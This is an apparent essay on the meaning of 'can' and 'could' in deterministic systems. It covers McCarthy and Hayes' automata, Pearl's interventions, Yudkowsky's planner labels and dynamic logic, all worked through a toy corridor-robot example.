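To test automaton 3, we reconnect automaton 1 and cut the line from automaton 3. Automaton 1 still sends 2 at time 0, so automaton 2 goes to state 2 + 2 × s3, which is 2 if we feed in 0 and 4 if we feed in 1. No signal is negative, so automaton 2 can't move to a lower state, and automaton 3 cannot put it in state 1. In 2000, McCarthy gave the reason that automaton 1's output already puts automaton 2 in state 1 at time 1. He must have meant state 2, since otherwise automaton 2 would reach state 1 after all.

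Automaton 1 has no goals and considers no alternatives, so "can" in this sense does not imply agency. McCarthy separates what an agent can achieve from what it knows about its abilities. A chess player may know from a newspaper column that he can give checkmate in three moves before he has worked out how. McCarthy's later paper *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) makes free will depend on a system's internal structure, because free will requires computing the possible actions and their consequences before choosing one.

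Under this definition, an automaton also "can" bring about results it has no influence over. Automaton 1 reaches state 5 at time 5 whatever signals automaton 3 sends, so automaton 3 "can" put automaton 1 in state 5. Chellas's operator had the same defect, and we can apply the same remedy by also requiring that some other sequence of signals would prevent the result. McCarthy and Hayes already use a requirement of this kind to define causation when they say that p caused a condition if changing p's output would prevent it.

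### Signals from outside the system

A system may also receive signals that none of its automata send. McCarthy and Hayes give two definitions for this case:

- **Can-a.** Some fixed sequence of p's outputs achieves the goal whatever signals arrive from outside.
- **Can-b.** Some automaton, put in p's place, would achieve the goal whatever signals arrive from outside. Its outputs may depend on what it receives.

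In 1969 they did not know which was preferable. By 2000 McCarthy expected both to be useful.

Suppose an outside signal determines, just before the robot moves, which room gets the 3 units. On the first definition the robot can't get 3 units, because either command would fail for one of the two signals. On the second it can, because a program that compared the readings would send it to the right room each time. If we cover the sensors, it can't on either definition, because any program would receive the same input in both cases and so send the same command.

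The subjective reading of "can" led to the same answer for a robot with covered sensors, but it depended on what the robot knew, whereas can-b depends only on what information reaches the robot's program.

The choice of definition also affects the logic. In a closed system, "can" is an ordinary ◇, and a state is accessible if some sequence of p's signals leads to it. Kenny's card example doesn't work there because the order of the pack is part of the system's state. If the order depends on an outside signal instead, can-a behaves like Brown's "can" and the example works again. McCarthy and Hayes have to decide which signals come from outside, much as Brown had to decide which outcomes belong to an action.

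### Where to make the cut

On all these definitions, what p can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. If we replaced the robot's program with one that always goes right, the new program could still make the robot go left. In McCarthy's political example, East Germany denied its citizens choices, but not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

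It is odd to say that a person's abilities don't depend on strength, skill or memory. McCarthy and Hayes answer by moving the cut further inside the person, so that more of the person counts as surroundings. The table applies three cuts to some of their examples.

| Place of the cut | Jump over a building | Ride a unicycle without having learnt | Dial a secret number without knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
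| At the joints | Can | Can | Can |
| At the nerves to the muscles | Cannot | Can | Can |
| At the "organ of will" | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

If we cut at the joints, we may feed in any joint motion, including one that would carry the person over a building. If we cut at the nerves, the muscles' limits apply, but we may still feed in the nerve signals of an expert unicyclist. We can also cut at the organ of will, an imagined part that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge and tries to carry out the decisions. A decision to dial the President's private number then fails if the person doesn't know the number, though he can dial those digits. McCarthy admits that nobody can define this organ precisely, and he doesn't expect it to correspond to a particular part of the brain.

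Even this cut does not explain why someone might say she can't leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings. We could keep narrowing "can" until it covered only what a person actually does, as it does in a functional frame, but McCarthy and Hayes point out that such a notion would be superfluous. In *Free will and determinism*, a letter to a colleague, McCarthy (1984) stood by the definition but conceded that the 1969 paper had not made clear enough that the many uses of "can" require many different systems of automata.

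Whether Larry, who has a phobia of red candy, can take a piece depends on where we make the cut. If his phobia prevents the organ of will from ever deciding to take one, we ignore the phobia, and he can. If he decides to take one but the phobia stops his hand, he can't. Most people would say that he can't in either case. This definition ignores whether an agent responds to reasons, which was the best ground for treating Larry differently from the robot.

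This omission can also mislead a machine that makes plans. Suppose a second door leads from the left room to a room with 10 units, but the robot's program never lets it go through two doors in a row. Some sequence of commands would take the robot to the 10 units, so by the definition it can get them. If it goes left for that reason, it will stop after the first door and get 1 unit, when it could have had 3. The definition lets us choose all of p's future signals, but an agent choosing its first step may not be able to count on itself to take the second.

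### Dividing the world into parts

Before cutting p's output lines, we have to decide which part of the world p is. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a group of people in a room. One divides the scene into people, while the other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another.

What an automaton can do can depend on which division we use. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a table that is too heavy for one person to lift, and neither would help if the other started to lift. On the first division, neither person can lift the table. On the second, the automaton made of their heads can lift it, because we may send lifting signals to both bodies at once.

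McCarthy and Hayes think the first Martian has the better case, because a person's head interacts more closely with that person's body than with other heads. When the meeting is over, the heads will stop interacting with each other but will keep interacting with their bodies.

They also sketch a mathematical argument. The states of an automaton that has k states and receives no signals from outside can be written into different cells of a grid with m rows and n columns, where mn is at least k. Each row then stands for a state of one smaller automaton and each column for a state of another, so every way of filling the grid divides the original automaton into two parts. Four states can fill a two-by-two grid in 24 ways, though some of these differ only in the names of rows and columns.

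In a good division, each part needs only a few different signals from the other. McCarthy and Hayes argue that few automata have any such division, so an automaton that has one is very unlikely to have a second, really different one. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things is almost certainly unique and objective, and that the notion of "can" based on it has a preferred status.

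They did not work out the numbers, and the argument assumes that the world is like an automaton picked at random. Even if it succeeds against the second Martian, it does not determine where an agent ends. We can divide the room into people and still place the cut at the joints, the nerves or the organ of will. We can also treat the robot's program as the agent, or the program together with its motors, and neither choice is as strange as grouping all the heads together.

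The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks such choices affect even the direction of cause and effect. In a 1996 lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, he uses a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye and hand. If we study the object, the hand's movement causes a light ray to change its angle. If we study the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move. A designer can still cut the output lines, because she knows which wires leave the program. But this method helps less if we want "could have done otherwise" to state a fact that doesn't depend on how we divide up the world.

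### Pearl's interventions

The cut is very similar to what Pearl calls an intervention, an operation he uses to analyse causation. In the lecture's example, a multiplier doubles its input, so Y = 2X, and an adder adds 1 to the result, so Z = Y + 1. To find out what would happen if someone set Y to 0, we replace Y = 2X with Y = 0. Z is then 1, and X is unaffected.

We could rearrange the original equations as Y = Z − 1 and X = Y/2, but they would then describe a device in which Z determines Y and Y determines X. If we replace the equation for Y with Y = 0, X becomes 0 and Z can have any value. So to work out the effect of an intervention, we need to know which mechanism sets each variable, as well as the equations.

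Cutting the line from automaton 1 is an intervention on its signal. We delete the rule "2 if a1 = 0, otherwise 1" and supply a 1 instead. Pearl usually asks what would follow from a given intervention, whereas McCarthy and Hayes ask whether any sequence of interventions on p's signals would achieve a goal. Pearl credits the idea of replacing equations in this way to the economist Herman Wold, who proposed it in 1960.

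Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. An observer who knows the robot's program and sees it go left should infer that the left room held more charge. But if we feed in the left command, the charges stay the same and the robot gains 1 unit. A robot that treated its own left turn as evidence would expect more charge on the left, which is no basis for comparing the rooms. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, mentions patients who would avoid the doctor to make it less likely that they were seriously ill.

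An intervention also has to set a variable to a definite value. Pearl imagines a diner who wishes she had asked her taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. One driver in ten takes every customer to the third restaurant. The others go to the first eight times in nine and to the second once in nine. Overall, 80% of rides end at the first restaurant and 10% at each of the others, which suggests an even chance between the second and third if the driver avoids the first. But if each driver keeps to the restaurants he already uses, nine in ten will go to the second. The model doesn't specify what drivers would do with fewer choices, so Pearl's operation can't determine where she would have gone. Likewise, "not going right" is a definite option for the robot only because it has just one other command.

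### What the altered system leaves out

In the three-automaton example, automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 because of what happens when automaton 1 is in state 0 and automaton 2 receives a 1. That never happens in the original system, where automaton 1 always sends 2 from state 0. So the claim about what automaton 1 can do is true because of how a different system behaves. Claims about what the robot can do also depend on a different system, since after the cut its memory may contain "right is greater" while its motors receive the command to go left.

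Pearl compares his operation to what Lewis called a "little miracle". But Lewis's miracle would have changed the result of the robot's comparison, whereas McCarthy and Hayes place the break at the output line, after the comparison has finished. The later break doesn't distort the calculation of where the left command leads, because all of p's output lines are cut and the state of its memory can't affect anything else in the system.

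An incompatibilist can accept the whole calculation and still deny that the robot had the power to go left, since with its output lines intact it was never going to send that command. McCarthy and Hayes reply, in effect, that a program deciding what to do has no use for a stricter notion of "can". It doesn't know its output until it has finished reasoning, so it may as well consider everything its outputs could achieve. But their definition doesn't mention ignorance, so by that definition automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 even if someone has already computed that it won't.

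The cut also requires new signals from outside the system. Pearl says in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* that if a model includes the entire universe, interventions disappear, because nothing separates what acts from what it acts on. We have assumed that the robot's whole world is deterministic, so nothing in that world corresponds to the signals we feed in.

Gallow (2023) proposes a theory based on interventions on which, even under determinism, a different choice would have required neither a violated law nor different initial conditions. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* expresses doubts about this theory. McCarthy and Hayes keep the past fixed and drop one of the system's equations. This is harmless when the robot compares rooms but can go wrong if someone offers it a bet on whether the laws hold.

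## How a search labels outcomes as reachable before it chooses

McCarthy and Hayes had to imagine an outsider feeding signals into the robot's output lines. A planning program doesn't need an outsider, because it tests its commands on a model of the corridor before it sends anything to the motors. As it searches, it marks every state it has found a way to reach. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky argues that people are reporting this kind of mark when they say what they could do.

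### Five states and three rounds

His example is forward chaining, or forward search, a simple strategy for a kind of planner found among the first artificial intelligence systems. The programmer supplies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which leads from one state to another. The program builds a collection of the states it has found a way to reach, and it has a plan once the collection includes the goal. A program that has no single goal can keep adding states until there are no more to add, then choose the one it ranks highest.

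Suppose the corridor robot's transition graph has five states: Start, Left, Right, Store (a storeroom behind the right room) and Locked. Arrows lead from Start to Left, from Start to Right, and from Right to Store. No arrow leads to Locked. The robot charges once, where its trip ends, and gains 1 unit in Left, 3 in Right, 2 in Store, 10 in Locked and nothing at Start.

The program begins by labelling Start. In each round, it follows every arrow out of the states it labelled in the previous round. If an arrow leads to a state without a label, the program labels that state "reachable" and records the arrow.

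| Round | Arrows followed | New labels | All labelled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | None | Start | Start |
| 1 | Start to Left, Start to Right | Left, Right | Start, Left, Right |
| 2 | Right to Store | Store | Start, Left, Right, Store |
| 3 | None | None | Start, Left, Right, Store |

The third round adds no labels, so the search stops. The program compares the values of the labelled states, which are 0, 1, 3 and 2, and picks Right. Its record shows that the arrow from Start led there, so the program outputs "go right". Locked has the highest value of all, but the program doesn't consider it because it has no label. If Store had held 5 units, the program would have picked Store and read two commands from its record.

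Every step of the search is deterministic, so the same graph and values always produce the same labels and output. The search labels four states as reachable, although the robot will only ever be in two of them.

A search can extend the label from one outcome to another because reachability is transitive. Someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way to drive from San Jose to Berkeley. In Yudkowsky's example, you can break a window because you can throw a rock and the rock would break it. But throwing the rock isn't a consequence of an earlier act in the plan, so the planner has to count it as something you can do without deriving this from anything else.

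The robot's program treats the motor commands "go left" and "go right" as available by stipulation. If it counted only the command it will send as available, it would have nothing to compare. But every label on a later state depends on the arrows in the graph, and the program can be wrong about those arrows.

A missing label doesn't yet mean "cannot". After the first round, Store has no label only because the program hasn't got that far. Yudkowsky therefore gives the planner a separate mark for states that it has ruled out. Sometimes a single argument rules out many states at once. He imagines having to cover at least one of three boards with dominoes, each with 24 cells to cover. If you colour the cells grey and yellow in the right pattern, every domino covers one cell of each colour. Two of the boards have unequal numbers of grey and yellow cells, so you can tell that they can't be covered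 without trying any arrangements.

### What "could" reports

Yudkowsky argues that could-ness is "what it feels like to have found a chain of actions" that would lead to the state in question. He thinks people have an instinctive planning algorithm that keeps labels like the robot's, but they experience the labels as possibilities out in the world. In his view, possibility is in the mind, as probability is. When a coin has already landed, it shows either heads or tails, and a 50% probability of heads describes the uncertainty of someone who hasn't looked.

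He uses this to explain the original puzzle. Determinism is a claim about which action will happen, and the planner's labels were never predictions of that. But when people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action except one is impossible, as if the planner had to mark all the others as ruled out. This conflicts with the labels the planner has actually assigned.

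Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction when he claims that a man could jump off a cliff even though it is physically impossible that he will. Jumping is labeled reachable for this man, whom Yudkowsky calls NonSuicidalGuy, because it is one of his actions, but his decision algorithm will never select it. Yudkowsky also says it is impossible that the man will hit the ground. A commenter objected that this follows only if jumping is the only way he might hit the ground.

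Yudkowsky recommends adding "if I wanted" to claims about what one could do. This sounds like the conditional analysis, and one commenter identified his position as classical compatibilism. The search instead supposes that the output is "go left" and computes what follows. It doesn't compute what would have made the robot want to go left, so Lehrer's problem of the man who can't bring himself to try doesn't arise, at least when the search assigns the labels.

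### A branching theory inside a deterministic rule

McCarthy gives the idea a formal version in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. He uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their results. With his notation slightly simplified, it needs three expressions:

- Result(a, s) is the situation that results when the agent does a in situation s.
- Next(s) is the situation that actually follows s.
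- Occurs(a, s) means that the agent actually does a in s. If so, Next(s) = Result(a, s).

A theory that contains only Result is a branching theory, because it gives a result for each action but doesn't determine which action the agent takes. McCarthy then adds a rule of choice for an agent with two actions, a1 and a2. Choose(a1, a2, s) is a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise. A final formula, Occurs(Choose(a1, a2, s), s), means that the chosen action occurs. These additions make the theory deterministic.

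McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he has more money. In situation S0 he can do A1, which leads to S1 and $2 million, or A2, which leads to S2 and $1 million. What he does follows in four steps:

1. John has more money in S1 than in S2, so he prefers S1 to S2.
2. S1 is Result(A1, S0) and S2 is Result(A2, S0), so he prefers Result(A1, S0) to Result(A2, S0).
3. Choose(A1, A2, S0) is therefore A1.
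4. So Occurs(A1, S0) is true, and Next(S0) = S1.

The second step needs a value for Result(A2, S0), although A2 never occurs. This is consistent as long as we distinguish Result from Next. If Result(A2, S0) had to be the situation that actually follows S0, it would be S1, and John would have both $1 million and $2 million in S1.

For simplicity, McCarthy leaves out the axioms stating that A1 and A2 are exactly the actions available. So the list of actions is a premise here, as it was in the logics of ability.

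The results are also what McCarthy calls approximate situations, elements of whatever theoretical space the agent uses for its decisions, rather than complete states of the world. He thinks that inventing a good space is part of the problem of building human-level AI. Because the results are approximate, the robot can reason about Left without reasoning about a breach of the laws of physics. Under determinism, no complete state in which it has gone left can follow from the present complete state. But "in the left room with 1 unit" leaves out the contents of the robot's memory and nearly everything else, so the conflict doesn't arise in the model. List's agential states leave out detail in a similar way, but List wanted the branch to be real at the level of the agent, whereas McCarthy needs it only as a device for computing.

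McCarthy also uses the formalism to compare how much choice two situations offer. One situation is at least as free as another if every condition achievable by a single action from the second is also achievable by a single action from the first. If we count only conditions about the robot's location, neither Start nor Right is at least as free as the other, since Left is one step from Start and Store is one step from Right. Adding an arrow from Start to Locked would make Start freer than it was. People usually want more choices, as when someone drives to work so that she can shop on the way home, but they sometimes want fewer, as when they burn their bridges. McCarthy found the conditions for wanting fewer choices too difficult to formalise.

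### Why anyone would build a machine like this

In a talk titled *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) explains why a deterministic machine might work out the results of several actions when it will perform only one. His example is a simulated world in which the program settles every event from the start. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, and it goes right. According to Drescher, the reasoning about the left move is exactly what ensures that the left move doesn't happen. He concludes that choice is a kind of computation, which really occurs even though its outcome was already determined, just as people really add up a list of numbers even though the sum was already determined. His 2006 book, *Good and Real*, sketches computational models of choice meant to suit a purely mechanical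 universe.

The comparison with addition shows that the process is real, but not that it should be called a "choice". When Yudkowsky made the same comparison, a reader replied that you could just as well point to the whole deterministic process and say that it is *not* a choice.

Anna Salamon asked a more practical question, which was why machines that consider alternatives should do better than deterministic machines of other designs. In her terms, a could/would/should agent has a list of actions it "could" take and the payoff it "would" get from each, and it takes the action with the highest payoff. Salamon points out that you can build such an agent around any made-up list. If a robot's list included "fly" with the highest payoff, 50 units, the robot would send the command to fly and stay where it was. So the agent's structure can't by itself explain why that structure is useful.

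Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts*, takes the designer's view. Suppose the world responds to what the robot does, and to what it would do given other inputs, but not to its internal wiring. A designer who wants the robot to gain charge then loses nothing by giving it the same calculation she would use to pick its action. Since she would compare the rooms, she can have the robot compare them. This also saves her work. An agent playing chess knows which move it has to answer and can concentrate on that position, whereas a designer who wanted to fix every reply in advance would have to consider positions that never come up.

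This explanation fails when the computation has important effects of its own. Salamon mentions the heat that computers give off. If the robot's search used 2 units of charge, the robot would finish with 1 unit, while a robot built to drive right without comparing options would finish with 3.

The agent also needs a way to calculate the payoffs. In a later post, *Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, Salamon uses Pearl's causal networks to do this and finds at least three plausible ways to set up the calculation.

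Some of Salamon's readers doubted that could/would/should agents form a real category. One said he could describe a planet the same way, since it "could" be elsewhere if other bodies had different masses, and it "should" move as gravitation requires. Another replied that we have to look at a thing's internal dynamics, and that nothing happening inside a planet can be interpreted as evaluating several possible outputs and predicting their consequences. The reply seems right, and it also applies to greedy John and the robot, since whether they consider alternatives depends on what happens inside them before they act.

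### Three things "reachable" may mean

So far "reachable" has meant that a sequence of actions in a transition graph leads from the starting state to a given state. Two other claims are easily confused with this one. The first is that the agent's actions would in fact lead there, which McCarthy and Hayes test by cutting the output lines. The second is that the search has already found a path and assigned the label. Because the graph is the agent's model of the world, any of these claims can be true while another is false.

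| Case | Path in the world | Path in the model | Path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, with the door open, after a full search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left, if its door has jammed since the programmer drew the map | No | Yes | Yes |
| Locked, if a caretaker has just opened it | Yes | No | No |
| Store, after only one round of search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Store, if a builder has bricked up its door and the robot has corrected its map but not its old labels | No | No | Yes |

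With the jammed door, the model and the label both mark a state as reachable when it isn't. After a single round of search, a state can be reachable in both the world and the model but not yet labelled. A correct search never labels a state that its current graph doesn't connect to Start, so the bricked-up storeroom can be labelled reachable only if the label is left over from an older graph.

Yudkowsky's thesis is about the label, and it fits the way people talk while deciding, since someone who hasn't yet seen a way to reach the goal won't say "I can get there". But it doesn't give the truth conditions of what they say. If the robot says that it could go left and the door has jammed, we will say that it was mistaken, although its search did everything correctly. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments made the related point that people often label a state as reachable when physics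 makes it impossible, and that many accidental injuries and deaths follow. He added that only evolution gives our labels any connection with reality.

The label is better understood as the agent's fallible judgment about the world. It explains why the agent treats an action as available, but we have to examine the doors and the motors to find out whether the agent is right.

### Options that never get a label

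A reader of Yudkowsky's post noticed that few algorithms consider all the options we would say they have. No one deciding what to do on a cliff considers jumping off it in a clown suit, yet that seems to be something one could do. A clever algorithm considers fewer options than a crude one. The reader asked whether more choices are "possible" for a slow algorithm than for a fast one, and suggested that the account should refer to the space of states rather than the algorithm that searches it.

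Backward chaining, which Yudkowsky also describes, illustrates the difficulty. It starts from the goal and looks for states that lead to it. If the goal is Store, the program marks Store, then Right, then Start, and has its plan without ever considering Left. The robot has the same doors, motors and map, and only the search method has changed, so it would be strange to conclude that the robot can no longer go left. Defining "could" by the model, as the reader suggested, avoids this result, but it gives an agent a vast number of options that it will never think of. That seems acceptable, because we tell chess players that they could have won with a move they didn't see.

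Agents also drop options on purpose. McCarthy notes that an agent often begins deciding after it has removed the actions with obviously bad consequences. He connects this with the remark "I could do that, but I really can't", where "could" refers to the full set of actions and "can't" means that the action has been pruned. Hasty pruning also removes whatever lies beyond the discarded state. Suppose Left holds 1 unit of charge, Right holds none and Store holds 5. A program that discards every room without charge on finding it will discard Right and never label Store. The robot will go left for 1 unit when it could have had 5. "It could have had 5" is a good criticism of the program, but it has to refer to the world or the map, because the program never found the path.

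If each of the robot's two readings is a whole number from 0 to 9, a lookup table with 100 entries can list the right command for every pair. A robot with this table behaves exactly like one that compares results, but it doesn't label any outcomes as reachable. McCarthy gives the real examples of a program that plays tic-tac-toe by looking up each position and Ken Thompson's chess programs, which play endgames with five or fewer pieces the same way. These programs lack free will in McCarthy's sense, while ordinary chess programs have it. Whoever filled the table may have run a search for each entry, but the machine that uses it doesn't repeat the search.

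McCarthy thought that experiments could sometimes detect the difference. In one proposal, an ape moves a lever that pushes a prize to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles towards the ape or towards a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them succeeded with the other 32 without trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it can predict the bounces. An ape that had only memorised the right move for each training arrangement would fail. The inference isn't quite certain, since an ape might find a shortcut that works for all 64 without following the prize from baffle to baffle.

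The table robot has no alternatives from its own point of view, but the left command would still take it into the left room. In ordinary speech, the second fact is enough for us to say that the robot could go left. McCarthy observes that people often practise an action so that they can respond at once, without comparing consequences. A driver who brakes by trained reflex hasn't labelled any outcomes as reachable, but she may still truly say afterwards that she could have swerved.

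The last test is an act that the agent could never want. NonSuicidalGuy's planner labels jumping as reachable because it labels all his actions that way, regardless of how they compare. Larry, who has a phobia of red candy, is harder to classify. If the phobia gives the candy a terrible value, his planner labels taking a piece as reachable and then rejects it. If the phobia keeps the thought from arising, the planner never considers taking a piece and so never labels it. If Larry can't take a piece in either case, the label is wrong in the first.

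A designer has a reason to treat such acts differently from the robot's left turn. If an action would lose the comparison whatever the readings were, she can delete it from the list without changing the machine's behavior. If she deletes "go left", the robot will do worse on the day when the left room holds 4 units. This fits the earlier reason for keeping the left command on the robot's list and leaving the candy off Larry's. But the designer sees this difference by considering how the comparison would turn out with other readings, and the label doesn't record that.

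### The feeling of possibility and possibility itself

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Joseph Knecht argued that the account is circular, because "reachable" just means "able to be reached" and Yudkowsky had challenged his readers to explain "could" without "can", "able" or "possible". Yudkowsky replied that the word doesn't matter and that we may call the label "fizzbin" instead. The search labels all actions "fizzbin", then gives the same label to the reliable consequences of anything already labeled. If the goal gets the label, the search outputs the actions on the path to it. A deterministic computer can follow this rule, which is stated without reference to possibility.

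Knecht objected that it would still be possible to label some states fizzbin and not others, so the account still relied on possibility. Another commenter answered that there are only the states the algorithm labels and the states it doesn't. That is correct about the algorithm. In the five-state graph, the program follows three arrows and stops, and we can describe the whole procedure without saying what it could have labelled. But the rule includes the phrase "reliable consequences", and for an action that the agent won't take, these are consequences of something that never happens. Yudkowsky conceded that the algorithm performs the kind of surgery on causal graphs used to compute counterfactuals, but denied that the supposed action therefore has to be physically possible.

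Knecht also asked how "if I wanted" differs from "if 1 = 2", given that determinism makes both false. Someone replied that we can coherently imagine a person much like Knecht with different wants, but we can't coherently imagine that 1 equals 2. Yudkowsky replied that the only difference is that it is obvious at once that 1 isn't 2, but you don't know which decision is determined until you have made it. The first reply is better for a planner, because the robot's model contains an arrow for "go left" that leads to a definite state, and contains nothing for "1 = 2".

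The clearest version of the charge that the account explains only a feeling is one critic's comparison with Mars. Someone ignorant of celestial mechanics may claim that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning the mechanics, he may still say that it could be "if it wanted", but this means only that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different. The critic thought that Yudkowsky's "could" was likewise a product of our ignorance of psychology. One can reply that the robot computes the results of several outputs and Mars doesn't. This explains why the label is useful to the robot, but it doesn't give the robot a power to do otherwise that the incompatibilist would recognise. Yudkowsky didn't claim that it does, and he wrote in the comments that "I could have chosen differently" uses another sense of "could".

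His claim that possibility is in the mind is weaker. He argues for it by challenging readers to say which arrangement of quarks corresponds to "there are three apples on the table, and there could be four", and how it differs from the arrangement in which there couldn't be four. One reader objected that a snapshot of the world contains no necessity either, since both necessity and possibility depend on rules for what may follow. By that test, determinism would be in the mind too. Another reader answered the challenge by describing two worlds. In the world where there could be four apples, three apples sit on an ordinary kitchen table. In the other, somebody has wired the table to a detonator that will set off 10 kilograms of explosive if anyone adds any weight. A planner that hadn't noticed the wires would still label the state with four apples as reachable, and it would be wrong about the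 table.

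## The modal logic of a search graph, and whether it explains anything

The labels that a search assigns can be translated exactly into dynamic logic, a modal logic with a separate diamond and box for each action. ⟨a⟩p means that doing a can lead to a state where p is true, and [a]p means that p is true in every state that doing a can lead to.

Computer scientists developed this logic to prove that programs are correct, since testing always leaves some inputs untried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* traces it to Tony Hoare, who in 1969 gave rules for statements of the form "if A is true before the program runs, B is true whenever it finishes". In 1976 Vaughan Pratt interpreted such statements as modal formulas, A → [a]B, where a is the program. According to Friedrichsdorf's *Dynamic logics* (1998), Krister Segerberg suggested in 1980 that a could also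 be something an agent does. Belnap objected to logics whose notion of action covers starter motors, but that breadth is an advantage when the agent is a robot.

### Naming the arrows

In the five-state graph, let *left* be the arrow from Start to Left, *right* the arrow from Start to Right, and *forward* the arrow from Right to Store. The name of each state also stands for the sentence "the robot is in that state". Then ⟨left⟩Left is true at Start. ⟨forward⟩Store is true at Right but false at Start, because no *forward* arrow leaves Start.

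Four operations build longer actions out of shorter ones:

- a;b is a followed by b.
- a∪b is either a or b.
- a∗ is a repeated any finite number of times, including none.
- p? does nothing if p is true, and fails if p is false.

At Start, ⟨right;forward⟩Store is true, and "go right, then forward" is a plan for getting to Store. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2019) note in *The Dynamic Logic of Policies and Contingent Planning* that when no action has more than one outcome, a sequence of actions is a plan for a goal if and only if the diamond formula for that sequence and goal is true.

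Let *move* be left∪right∪forward, so ⟨move⟩p means that a single arrow leads to a state where p is true. "Reachable" is then ⟨move∗⟩, the diamond for any finite sequence of moves. We need the star because a formula of basic modal logic covers only a fixed number of steps, as *The Modal Mu-Calculus* (2016) points out. For example, ⟨move⟩⟨move⟩Store covers paths of exactly two steps, and a longer corridor would need a longer formula.

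### Why reachability needs the smallest set

Reachability obeys this principle:

⟨move∗⟩p ↔ (p ∨ ⟨move⟩⟨move∗⟩p)

A state can reach p if and only if p is already true there or an arrow leads from it to a state that can reach p. This looks circular, because "can reach" appears on both sides, and it would be too weak as a definition. Suppose we add an arrow from Left to itself, so that the robot can wait there. Waiting in Left will never get the robot to Store, but the principle still holds if we count Left among the states that can reach Store, because the new arrow leads from Left to one of those states, namely Left itself.

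To exclude Left, we take the smallest set that contains the goal states and every state with an arrow into the set. Bradfield and Walukiewicz, in *The mu-calculus and model-checking*, write this as µX. p ∨ ⟨a⟩X, where µ means the smallest such set X. Logicians call it a least fixed point, because applying the rule to the finished set changes nothing. We can find it by taking the states common to every set that meets the condition. When the goal is Store, the set of all five states meets the condition, but the smallest set that does contains only Store, Right and Start, and every other set that meets it includes those three.

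We can also build the set from nothing, one stage at a time:

| Stage | What the rule adds | Set so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | Empty |
| 1 | Store, the goal | Store |
| 2 | Right, which has an arrow to Store | Store, Right |
| 3 | Start, which has an arrow to Right | Store, Right, Start |
| 4 | Nothing | Store, Right, Start |

Left never enters the set, even with an arrow to itself, because that arrow leads only back to Left, which is not in the set at any earlier stage. Each stage uses only the result of the one before, so the circularity causes no problem. Forward search found the states the robot could reach from Start, while this computation finds the states from which it could reach Store.

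### Deterministic actions with a branching union

An action is deterministic if it has at most one outcome from each state. For such an action, ⟨a⟩p implies [a]p for every p, so if the action can lead to p, it always does. The same implication made "possible" and "necessary" equivalent in a functional frame with only one diamond. In the robot's graph it holds for each of *left*, *right* and *forward*, but it fails for *move*. At Start, ⟨move⟩Left and ⟨move⟩Right are both true, but neither [move]Left nor [move]Right is, though [move](Left ∨ Right) is true. The robot must go to one room or the other, but neither room is necessary, even though each individual action is deterministic.

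The branching comes from how the two operators treat a union of actions. The formula [a∪b]p requires both actions to lead only to states where p holds, while ⟨a∪b⟩p requires that at least one of them can lead to such a state. "Can" and "must" therefore differ for the union of two deterministic actions that lead to different states.

We can now add the robot's policy. Let More be the sentence "the right room holds more charge than the left". The program is "if More, go right; otherwise go left", which dynamic logic writes as

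(More?;right) ∪ (¬More?;left)

This formula contains a union too, but only one of the two tests can succeed in any state, so the program as a whole is deterministic. With readings of 1 and 3, the following sentence is true at Start:

⟨left⟩Left ∧ ¬⟨policy⟩Left

It is consistent to say that the left command leads to the left room but the robot's program doesn't, because the two diamonds follow different arrows. If we delete every arrow that the policy doesn't use, and give a robot that has stopped an arrow back to its own state, each state has exactly one outgoing arrow and the frame is functional again. The robot's options are in the graph before we apply the policy.

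Herzig and colleagues warn that an arrow can stand for either an actual transition or a merely possible one. They use one operator, Poss, for what an action could lead to, and another, Happ, for what the agent actually does and what follows. With Poss, it is true that *left* could lead to the left room, but with Happ, it is false that the agent goes left and ends up there. Emiliano Lorini and Robert Demolombe proposed a logic with both operators, in which Happ implies Poss. Their logic doesn't include the reverse implication, which would make everything possible happen, as in a functional frame.

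The branching graph is not just a shorter description of the robot's deterministic world with some detail left out, because it fails dynamic logic's exact test for this, bisimilarity. Two graphs are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that paired states agree on every simple sentence, and every arrow from one state matches an arrow from its partner, where the two arrows end in paired states. Bisimilar graphs make the same formulas true. Start has arrows to both Left and Right, so ⟨move⟩Left and ⟨move⟩Right are both true there. No state in a functional frame can be paired with Start, because a state with only one successor can't make both formulas true if Left and Right are different places.

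List's four-state example also fails the test. He counts physical state 1 as agential state A, but A has an arrow to C and state 1 has no matching arrow. His branch therefore can't faithfully summarize what may follow state 1. The extra arrow in the robot's graph has a different source, since it stands for a command the program won't send.

### Actions with two outcomes

Suppose the storeroom door sometimes sticks, so that *forward* leads from Right either to Store or back to Right. At Right, ⟨forward⟩Store is still true, but [forward]Store is now false. The robot can reach the storeroom, but it can't guarantee that it will. This can happen even in a deterministic world, since the exact condition of the hinge may settle whether the door sticks, and the graph may leave that condition out.

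The graph can now branch in two ways. Arrows with different names represent different commands, and the policy selects one. Arrows with the same name represent outcomes the model leaves open, and applying the policy doesn't remove them. A robot programmed to drive into the storeroom still has two *forward* arrows at Right, but these don't give it a choice. A tree of histories has no command names, so Belnap had to add the agent's choices separately.

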